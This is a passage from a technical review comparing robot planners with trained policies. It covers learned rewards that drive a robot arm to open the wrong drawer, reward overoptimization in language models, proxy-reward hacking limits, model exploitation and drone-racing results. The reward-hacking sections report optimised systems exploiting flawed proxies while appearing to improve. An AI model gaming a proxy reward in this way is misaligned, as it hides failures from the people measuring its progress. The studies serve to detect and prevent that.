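The effect also appeared on a real arm with a matching cabinet. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 with the policies from each kind of training, with no further training on the robot. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion, a gap of 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, so an engineer tracking only the success rate would have seen an improvement in both cases.

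### How a good average hides the error

Developers often summarise a reward model's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but 0.539 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is an average over all the failures. In 352 of the 424 failed attempts the arm did something other than open the wrong drawer, usually making little progress, and Robometer's AUROC against these was .914. Only 72 were wrong-object failures, so

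.850 = (352/424) × .914 + (72/424) × .539

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been .76.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores dropped to almost zero, so they depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer (.75 on average) than to failed attempts that had opened the top one (.60). Its scores reflect whether the robot has opened a drawer, but depend little on which drawer the instruction names.

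### Which outcomes grow

The exponential formula from the first section, with its weights of exp(reward/λ), explains why successes and wrong-object failures rose together. When λ is large and optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, an outcome can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the average over all attempts, which Robometer scored at .32. Successes averaged .64 and wrong-object failures .61, so both became more frequent and replaced attempts that had achieved little.

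The real-arm figures make a simple worked example. The starting policy's outcomes were 10.8% successes, 8.3% wrong-object failures and 80.9% other failures. Robometer's average scores for the videos of these trials were .34, .59 and .01. At λ = 0.25, the calculation is

successes: 10.8 × exp(.34/.25) = 42

wrong-object failures: 8.3 × exp(.59/.25) = 88

other failures: 80.9 × exp(.01/.25) = 84

Dividing each number by their sum, 214, gives about 20%, 41% and 39%.

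| λ | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 11% | 8% | 81% |
| 1 | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 88% | 3% |

This illustration shows how one reward can seem helpful at first and then harmful. Success nearly doubles by λ = 0.25 but has fallen below its starting level by λ = 0.1. A planner that chose among this policy's attempts with the same scores and λ would shift towards the upper drawer in the same way. The illustration doesn't predict the hardware results. It gives every attempt with the same outcome the same score, and the actual training took place in simulation, where wrong-object failures scored slightly below successes.

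### A prediction made before training

The rule uses only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it on a second task before any training. The arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the red cube. When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was.

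The rule therefore predicted trouble when the nearly red decoy was in the second position. With the cubes in this order, training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training on Robometer reduced wrong-cube stacks from 18% to zero, as predicted. They also predicted that mixing in a clearly blue decoy would prevent the problem, because Robometer distinguished blue from red better. Wrong-cube stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

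In all nine studies, the rule correctly predicted whether a learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true reward. Seven of these predictions came before training. The size of the effect is harder to predict. For the drawer policy trained on Robometer, the formula predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the measured rise over eight runs was 10.2 points. For another reward, it predicted a 28-point rise in success, and training achieved 16 points. The formula can only shift probability among behaviours the policy already has, whereas training can also produce new ones.

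### Selection and training on the same reward

A planner and a policy can follow the same formula in theory and still differ in practice. The best-known comparison comes from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Its scores counted as the truth, and it labelled pairs of answers from which smaller reward models learned. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models either by best-of-n selection, as with the robot verifiers described earlier, or by training the language model with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in true score, R, followed

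best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α describes the gain and β the damage from over-optimisation, and each method has its own values. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The formulas imply that best-of-n loses all its gain at twice its peak distance, and RL at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

But KL divergence from the starting policy is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000. RL moved much further from the starting policy, both when improving the answers and when over-optimising them. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the learned score, the two methods looked far more alike. RL at first needed a larger rise in the learned score for the same true gain, but then reached a higher peak in the true score. These results give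 no reason to think training is inherently more prone to over-optimisation than selection, at least for systems that answer once and don't have to act on the consequences.

Some of the gap between learned and true scores comes from noise. If a learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of the apparent gain from picking high scores is real. Noise of this kind never makes the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The drawer failure had a different origin, because the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts.

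Training a policy directly on preferences, without a reward network, doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in RL also fits this kind of training.

The number of labels limits what either method can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most about

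σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this maximum, but it can still do harm. Labels also bring slowly diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the maximum gain by only 41%. In tests with language models, a curve of this shape fitted the results of both best-of-N selection and exponential reweighting closely.

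This limit is a best case, so staying below it isn't necessarily safe. With 500 comparisons, log M is 6.2, but the robot-arm verifier that Bakshi and Bose trained on 500 pairs already did harm with 16 candidates, where K is only 1.8.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison for robots. They froze a drawer policy, which generates its motions from noise, and trained a small selector to pick one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it. They also trained the whole policy on the same reward.

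| Trained on Robometer, five runs each | Success | Wrong-object failures | Rise in Robometer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector over 24 noise sequences | 19% → 7% | 18% → 83% | .31 to .49 |
| Whole policy | 23% → 31% | 17% → 20% | .06 on average |

This does not show that selection is more dangerous than training, because the selector raised Robometer's score at least five times as much as full training did. Most of the highest-scoring attempts had opened the wrong drawer. The selector's failures match the bottom row of the worked example, where optimisation is strong. The 24 sequences included good ones, since two selectors trained on true completion succeeded in 54 and 58 of 64 attempts. The selector also differs from a planner. It learned beforehand which sequences to favour and picked one once per attempt, while a planner compares new candidates at every moment. No robot study seems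 to have compared a planner with a trained policy at an equal gain in the same learned reward.

### Is exploitation easier to find in a trained policy?

One argument for training a policy is that it no longer changes once finished, so developers can look for exploitation before release. A planner keeps searching while in use, so it may not exploit an error in its reward until after release.

The first half of the argument holds for common failures. A policy that opens the wrong drawer in 24% of trials will almost certainly do so at least once in 20 tests, and its developers can then retrain it. A planner in an unfamiliar situation may also search out the action that its reward overrates most, which a trained policy doesn't do.

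But someone has to measure the right thing. The drawer policy passed both of the usual checks, and the researchers found the problem because they also recorded how far the upper drawer had moved. Choosing such a measurement requires thinking of the failure in advance. Rare failures also take many tests to find. Even 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand in situations like those tested.

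A policy with fixed weights can behave differently in different situations. Robometer's rewards favoured the second position in the stacking task, so training with the red cube there may have taught the policy to take whichever cube is in that position. Such a policy would pass every test in that arrangement but fail if someone swapped the cubes. The simulated mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese had a similar problem, even though its reward was correct.

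The second half of the argument is weaker. Once engineers have fixed a planner's reward, model and settings, the planner also turns situations into actions by a fixed procedure, apart from its random sampling, so they can run it through the same simulated tests as a policy. They can also test its scorer before release, for example with the 100 ranked pairs of proposals that Bakshi and Bose used for calibration. The rule from the drawer study would also work for a planner that draws its candidates from the starting policy.

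The planner and the policy still differ in untested situations, where the planner can run into new errors in its reward and the policy may repeat behaviour that suited only its training. Which does more damage depends on how good the reward is and how varied the training was, so a fixed policy isn't necessarily safer.

Examining the reward early takes less work for both approaches. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 labelled attempts by the starting policy for their check, while a single training run took 5,040 attempts. On a real robot, a person can label enough attempts for the check from video.

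### Limits on actions and limits on visited states

The simplest precaution is to stop training early. A KL penalty can have much the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In the drawer task, stopping early reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A second study began with a policy that had already been exposed to Robometer. After a quarter of the training, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points. By the end, they had risen by 8.4 and 3.8 points. Both grew at every checkpoint in between, so no stopping point would have kept the gain in success without the added failures.

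A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions in each state, but small differences in actions can add up. If the corridor robot turns slightly further left at every step than the copied policy would, it soon reaches places that the copied policy never visits. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore proposed limiting how much the policy's visited states and actions differ from those of a base policy, such as one copied from demonstrations.

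They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking, in their definition, means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If s is the square root of the χ² divergence between the two policies' visited states and actions, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · s) / r

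with each gain in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. This resembles the planner's guaranteed gain in the previous section, but it covers everything the policy visits over the whole task, whereas the planner's version covers one choice among proposals. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. At s = 1.25, the true gain is at least 0.31. At s = 2 the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the one it started from.

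In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. The true objective was to shorten everyone's journey, and the hand-written proxy was average speed. Without a limit, the trained cars blocked the on-ramp, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs. The language model's proxy reward was learned, and the other three were hand-written.

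| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² limit on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | |

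For a language model that gives a single answer, limits on actions and on visited states are equivalent, so the last column compares only KL with χ². Limiting visited states helped most in the insulin task. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

For each limit, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a robot's developers wouldn't have. They also had to estimate the distance between visited states with a discriminator, much like the one in adversarial imitation, and the discriminator can make errors.

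*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy against the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. This tightens the guarantee slightly, from 0.31 to 0.35 at s = 1.25 in the example above. In five simulated environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the limit on visited states. An engineer still has to choose r, and the guarantee covers only states and actions that the base policy can reach.

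None of these limits addresses a mistake the base policy already makes. The drawer policy could open the upper drawer more often without visiting any new kind of state. That change also wouldn't count as reward hacking under the definition above if the true reward is task completion, because the policy succeeded more often.

### New labels and a repaired reward

Fixing mistakes of this kind requires changing the reward itself, for example by using fresh labels. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting training into k equal stages and retraining the reward model on new labels before each one. In their formula for RL, this adds β · d · log k to the final true score, so four stages add twice as much as two. The noise captured in α remains. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and they did not test it.

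Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 simulator-labelled robot attempts. Three quarters of the attempts were by policies from earlier training, including some policies optimised against a learned reward. Training the drawer policy with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer from the same starting policy, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave about the same result as the classifier alone, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

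They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the camera images again and has Robometer score the new images. If the arm opened the upper drawer by mistake, for example, the new images show the arm in front of a cabinet with that drawer still closed. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27.

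Training on the re-rendered reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-cube stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies but had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

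In a control experiment, rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit comes from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Nearly all successful attempts had nudged another drawer slightly, so they lost their reward too.

Re-rendering suits training because the simulator already has every object's position and can redraw the scene after each attempt. A planner on a real robot would need to build a simulation of its surroundings and run it while the robot waits. Re-rendering also corrects only the reward a robot gets for moving the wrong object, so a reward model that scored a weak grip on the right drawer incorrectly would still do so.

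## Which copes better with disturbances and inaccurate models?

A robot with a flawless reward can still slide into someone on a wet floor, but planners and policies fail in different ways. A planner whose dynamics model assumes a dry floor brakes too late. Because it plans only a few seconds ahead, it can also steer into trouble that starts later. A policy makes no predictions while the robot moves, so it can't act on a wrong one. But it responds reliably only in situations like those in its training, so if every training floor was dry, its commands during a slide may be useless.

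### Replanning

Suppose a worn wheel pulls the corridor robot 2 cm to the left every 0.2 seconds, and the dynamics model leaves this out. If the robot followed a three-second plan to the end, it would finish 30 cm off course. If the robot instead measures its position and replans at every step, the planner steers it back, and the error stays at a few centimetres.

Small deviations can also grow. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived a bound on how much worse the result can be if a robot continues with an old plan. In their analysis, each step can multiply the deviation by a sensitivity factor that depends on the situation. With a factor of 1.2, a deviation of 1 cm becomes 2.5 cm after five steps and 6.2 cm after ten. The factor is large near the hinge of a door, where a small movement of the robot's hand turns the door by a wide angle.

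Their method replans only when the measured state differs from the predicted one by more than a tolerance

ε = ε₀ · exp(−a·d) · exp(−b·L)

where d is the recent deviation from the plan, L is an estimate of the local sensitivity, and ε₀, a and b are settings. On a real arm that opened doors and rearranged T-shaped blocks, it succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 of 50 for replanning at every step, and it queried the model over 80% less often. When the researchers added disturbances in simulation, the method replanned more often and the success rate held up.

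Replanning corrects for where the robot has ended up, but it doesn't correct the model. If the model is based on braking on a dry floor, every new plan on a wet floor still underestimates the stopping distance. Once the robot is sliding, there may be no command that can stop it in time, so engineers also add margins, such as a lower speed limit.

### A learned value for what lies beyond the horizon

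The simulated Hopper in Bakshi and Bose's experiments mostly fell after the 20 steps that its planner looked ahead. A longer horizon takes more computation and relies on predictions further into the future. A common alternative is to add a learned value V, which estimates how much reward will follow the last predicted state. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, write the score of a plan with H steps as

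score = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

If the corridor robot could reach a comfortable spot in three seconds but would then be stuck behind a crowd, a good V gives that spot a low value, and the planner chooses another route.

V is a trained network, so a planner that uses it takes on some of a policy's weakness: the estimate is reliable only for states like those in training. Looking further ahead reduces the damage. In the bound that Lin and colleagues use, a value that is wrong by up to ξ can lower the planner's total reward by at most

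2γ^H / (1 − γ^H) · ξ

With γ = 0.99, this is 198ξ for a horizon of one step, 39ξ for five steps and 9ξ for 20. Errors in the dynamics model add a separate term.

### Training under randomised conditions

For a policy, the usual remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws physical properties θ, such as mass, friction or drag, from a chosen range. Training then maximises

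average over θ of (total reward of the policy in a simulator with properties θ)

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) varied a drone's mass and inertia by up to 30% in either direction. They also gave the policy its ten most recent states and actions. In principle, a policy can use this history to detect that the drone is heavier than usual and adjust.

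Without such clues, a policy has to compromise. Suppose the corridor robot needs half a metre to stop on a dry floor and a metre on a wet one. If it can't tell the floors apart and collisions are heavily penalised, it learns to allow a metre on every floor. Training on a wider range of conditions therefore tends to make a policy slower or more cautious, and if the range is too wide, the policy no longer learns the task well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) attributes low success rates and poor transfer in earlier obstacle-racing policies partly to excessive randomisation. Other policies had the opposite problem of being fitted to a single track.

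### Three controllers on one racetrack

The best-known direct comparison comes from drone racing. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) tested two planners and a policy on flying through a series of gates as fast as possible. All three had hand-written objectives.

The first planner, trajectory tracking, followed a time-optimal trajectory that a program had spent hours computing beforehand. MPC kept the drone as close as possible to where the trajectory said it should be at each moment. The second planner, contouring control, followed a path without a fixed timetable, and MPC traded progress along the path against distance from it. The policy trained with RL had no path to follow. At each step it received

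reward = old distance to the next gate − new distance − 0.01 · rotation rate

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing.

The two planners used the same simple model of the drone that the policy was trained on. Song and colleagues tested all three controllers on this model with a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag, then in a simulator with realistic aerodynamics, and finally on a real drone.

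| Success rate | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

Trajectory tracking had the fastest average lap on the nominal model, at 4.92 seconds compared with 5.14 for the policy. But a time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections. In earlier work, the same method flew a real drone with a 100% success rate when it planned with a lower thrust limit, but a lap took 6.12 seconds, compared with 5.35 for the policy's real laps. The table therefore compares the three methods only at the limit, and a planner can be reliable if it flies more slowly and keeps some thrust in reserve.

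### A better objective, on the same track

RL might have outperformed MPC because it finds better solutions or because it had a better objective. To find out which, Song and colleagues trained a policy on the tracking objective, with the same cost weights as the MPC. The MPC followed the trajectory more closely than this policy in both simulators, but both controllers failed in the realistic one. They then trained two policies without randomisation, one to track the trajectory and one to make progress through the gates. Only the progress policy got through every gate in the realistic simulator.

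They conclude that RL's advantage came from its objective. When a drone falls behind a timed trajectory, the tracking cost pulls it towards the point it should have reached by now, even if the direct way there cuts a corner or hits a gate. The progress reward lets the drone take a new path from its current position.

Song and colleagues didn't test a planner that optimises gate progress, because the classical solvers behind their MPC can't handle that reward. The sampling planners described earlier could use it, since they need only a number for each candidate, but they would probably also need a learned value to plan beyond the next gate. The results therefore don't show that planning is less robust than a trained policy when both optimise the same task-level reward.

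A learned reward fitted to people's judgements of whole clips reflects outcomes to some extent, much like gate progress, but one that mostly measures closeness to a recorded path would probably have the same weakness as tracking.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared MPC with trained policies on the same tracking task, and MPC did better in most tests. On a real racing trajectory, its average position error was 20 cm, compared with 53 cm for the policies, though MPC also ran twice as often.

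The kind of command mattered even more in these tests. Some controllers set the thrust of each rotor directly. Others set the total thrust and the rotation rates, and a fast low-level controller worked out the rotor speeds. In a realistic simulator with an unexpected 20-millisecond delay, the policies that set rotor thrusts directly crashed on the four fastest trajectories, and the MPC that did so crashed on two of them. With the low-level controller, both completed every trajectory.

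Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, found a similar pattern when they compared two policies over six laps. The policy that commanded the motors directly took 15.75 seconds in simulation and 17.35 in reality, a slowdown of 1.60 seconds. The policy that used a low-level controller took 17.14 and 17.40, a slowdown of only 0.26. Much of a planner's or policy's apparent robustness can therefore come from the controller underneath it, so a fair comparison has to use the same controller for both.

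### A planner inside the policy

*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. A neural network takes as input the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates, and outputs cost weights for the next few time steps. An MPC solver with a physical model of the drone then finds the commands with the lowest cost. RL trains the network on the hand-written gate-progress reward by calculating how a change in the cost weights would change the solver's commands.

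The version they raced looks only two steps ahead. During training, a second network called the critic learns the long-term value of each state, and the costs come to reflect it. In a hovering task, Romero and colleagues could predict the final step's cost weights from the slope and curvature of the critic's value function. The learned costs therefore act much like a value at the end of the horizon.

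They compared this controller in simulation with a plain network, trained with the same reward, and with an MPC that tracked a time-optimal trajectory.

| Success rate (average speed) | Plain network | Tracking MPC | Actor-critic MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal course | 75% (7.7 m/s) | 65% (4.2 m/s) | 90% (6.5 m/s) |
| Vertical course | 54% (10.6 m/s) | 72% (4.3 m/s) | 64% (10.1 m/s) |
| Vertical course with wind | 6.5% (10.7 m/s) | 0% (6.4 m/s) | 83% (10.8 m/s) |

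On the first two courses, the drones started up to three times as far from the usual starting point as in training. The wind was a constant force of one and a half times the drone's weight over a two-metre stretch, and neither of the trained controllers had flown in wind before. The actor-critic MPC probably coped because the wind left the drone at an unfamiliar position and speed, where the solver's physical model still applied but the plain network had to extrapolate.

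The tracking MPC did best on the vertical course without wind because it could not follow the fast solution, which turns the drone upside down to accelerate towards the ground. Instead, it cut the thrust and let the drone drop, which is slower and safer.

The actor-critic MPC also kept a higher success rate than the plain network when Romero and colleagues changed the drone's mass, inertia or maximum rotation rate after training. On a real drone in ordinary conditions, the two performed about equally. Their success rates were 87.5% and 85.7%, which would fit seven out of eight flights and six out of seven, and their lap times were almost identical.

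The network with the built-in planner is more robust but slower. Training took eleven and a half hours, compared with 21 minutes for the plain network, and each decision took 13.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.5. Nobody in this study trained the plain network with random wind, which would be the obvious fix, and would take less computation, if engineers know that wind is coming. The built-in planner is most useful for disturbances that nobody thought to include in training.

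### Racing without outside help

In Song and colleagues' real flights, motion-capture cameras around the arena measured the drone's position almost perfectly. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 42 such cameras to fly RL policies, without real-world fine-tuning, against human pilots. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, each drone had only one camera and motion sensors on board. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, an RL policy with a hand-written reward. It beat the other AI teams and then three world-champion human pilots in knockout races.

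Bahnam and colleagues randomised most of the drone's physical constants by 40% to 50% when training most of their policies. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed under control. The network ran on the flight controller and set the motor commands directly, 500 times a second. Direct motor control had failed when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it with delays, so a short delay and broad randomisation seem to make it workable.

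Faster policies were less reliable. The safest one took about 23 seconds for the two laps and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, with most failures due to development or hardware problems. A policy that took about 17 seconds succeeded in five of seven flights. In both crashes, the accelerometer had reached its limit, which made the drone's position estimate wrong. The team fixed this outside the policy by substituting predictions from a physical model whenever the accelerometer reached its limit, and the remaining three flights all succeeded. So even a policy that doesn't plan can depend on a dynamics model to estimate the robot's position.

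The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not reproduce the vision system's errors. Randomising mass and drag does not help with kinds of disturbance that the simulator lacks.

The choice of reward also affects how well a policy transfers from simulation to reality. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared policies trained with a dense reward for progress with policies trained with sparse rewards in races against an opponent. With the same simulator, randomisation and drone, the competitive policies transferred more reliably. The progress reward that worked well for Song and colleagues is evidently not the most robust choice in every setting.

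### When search exploits a learned model

The drone planners used equations of motion with measured constants. A robot that works from camera images often needs a dynamics model learned from data, and its planner may then find plans that work only in the model, a problem called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats it as a value inversion, in which the option that looks better under the model is worse in reality.

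*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how more search affects plans made with published models that predict image features. In one task, a simulated agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner, CEM, minimises the difference between the predicted final image and a picture of the goal, so it uses no reward learned from people. After 11 rounds of search, 56% of the plans reached the goal. This dropped to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted difference kept shrinking. Searching too hard against a learned reward causes the same problem, but here the error is in the predicted dynamics.

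Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner failed on 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six failed on at most 8%.

In the wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the problem to faulty data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both relationships and its validation error looked normal, but the search exploited the contradiction by selecting actions that were too large.

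They compared several remedies, each for a single plan without replanning.

| Planner in the wall task | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Three times as many samples | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

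The round-trip check uses a small extra network that takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action needed to move from one to the other. For example, a plan's pushes might add up to ten units while the predicted movement looks like the result of six. The planner lowers the plan's score for this mismatch, so it favours plans whose predicted states fit their actions. The check compares totals because the models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state.

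It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It brought no significant gain on the six combinations with little exploitation, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how many solved problems a planner loses.

Replanning hides much of the damage. With searches of only ten rounds and a second plan, CEM solved 88% of the wall problems without the check and 89% with it. Replanning helped less on a task where an arm moves a cube, and the check raised success there from 70% to 81%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little exploitation on a simulated swinging two-joint pendulum, where predicted and actual returns were close. It suggests that the likely reasons are a short horizon and replanning at every step.

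A more thorough remedy is to train the model on the planner's own actions and their results. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly runs the planner, records what its actions actually lead to, and adds these recordings to the model's training data. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, the reward also needed training on the planner's behavior, and labels on the planner's own trajectories helped most.

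In driving, the missing data are mostly crashes. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that a model trained on competent driving has few examples of what follows a mistake, so a planner that tries unusual manoeuvres will favour those the model overrates. They used partly trained driving policies and scripted disturbances to cause failures in simulation. An expert policy labelled every state with the action it would have taken and its estimate of the state's value, so the data include both mistakes and how to correct them. Their planner also subtracts a limited penalty for the predicted risk of collision.

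Policies trained inside a learned model can also learn to exploit its errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that such training lacks the trial and error in the real environment that would correct the model where data are scarce.

### When the learned value is too high

A planner can exploit an overestimated value at the end of its horizon in the same way. Lin and colleagues measured this overestimation in TD-MPC2, a widely used method that learns a dynamics model, a reward, a value and a policy together and plans with MPPI. The learned value was 15% too high for a simulated one-legged robot that had to stand, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 controllable joints.

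One proposed explanation for V's overestimates is a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The planner chooses the actions during training, so the recorded data show the results of its behaviour. But V is supposed to estimate what happens when the policy acts, and the policy often favours actions that the planner never takes. If V overrates one of those actions, the data contain no result to correct it. If the policy chose the actions during training, it would try the overrated action, and the worse-than-predicted result would correct the estimate.

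Their remedy trains the policy to maximise

value of its action + β · log(probability that the planner would take that action)

together with the usual bonus for randomness. The policy then stays close to actions whose results are in the data. This takes fewer than ten changed lines of code. It brought the estimates much closer to the actual returns and more than doubled the average return on humanoid locomotion tasks. On seven simpler tasks, the average improvement was slight.

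In two tasks, Lin and colleagues also tried a policy that only imitated the planner, and it did nearly as well. Staying close to the data evidently mattered more than the exact form of the constraint. In those tests, only the policy whose value V estimates was constrained, and the planner could still search freely.

### A learned reward when the dynamics change

Replanning and randomisation work the same way wherever the reward comes from. For example, the acrobatic drone that Merk and colleagues trained on preferences flew in reality without further training. But a disturbance can carry the robot into states where a learned reward is unreliable, and a planner then scores its options with that reward. A policy trained with randomisation will have visited many more unusual states beforehand, and the reward had to be accurate in those states too. If nobody ever judged a clip of a robot sliding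 towards a person, a policy trained with randomised floor friction learns from guessed rewards when the robot slides that way.

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on real robots. They trained networks in simulation to predict the reward, the long-term value and the dynamics from a robot's own sensors. They then kept the reward and value networks fixed and retrained only the dynamics model, on 15 to 30 minutes of data from the real robot. An MPPI planner then improved steadily on two tasks with a robot arm and two with a four-legged robot. Methods that retrained a whole policy on the robot made little progress or got worse.

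Levy and colleagues argue that a reward and a value only need to rank states correctly. A peg that is nearly in its hole is better than one that is far away, however slippery the gripper is. The dynamics model needs correcting because it has to predict what each command does on a particular robot. However, their reward network imitated a simulator's formula, not human judgement. Skalse and colleagues also proved that a learned reward can become ambiguous under new dynamics, so other rewards may not transfer as well.

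Once Qu and colleagues' planner is driving, it meets speeds, gaps and near-misses that differ from those in the original data, so they retrain the parts that predict reward and collision risk along with the dynamics. In their simulated tests, this made every type of collision rarer, whereas retraining the dynamics alone did not reduce every type. This retraining was possible because a simulator records collisions and computes the reward automatically. A reward learned from people's judgements would need new judgements of the new situations.

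## How do the two approaches compare in self-driving vehicles?

In 2023, a planner with a hand-written score beat learned competitors at a large driving competition. Reward-trained policies have since matched it on that benchmark, although the best-known one still compares several trajectories before the car moves. Most rewards in this field are rules written by engineers, and only a few systems have used a reward learned from data.

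### The hand-written planner that won in 2023

The competition used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop test measures how well a planner predicts what the human driver did next. In its closed-loop tests, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements (the non-reactive test) or follow a simple driving rule that responds to the car (the reactive test). The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on progress, comfort, speed and time-to-collision. An at-fault crash usually reduces it to zero.

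Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the planner behind the winning entry, PDM-Closed. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than twenty years old:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

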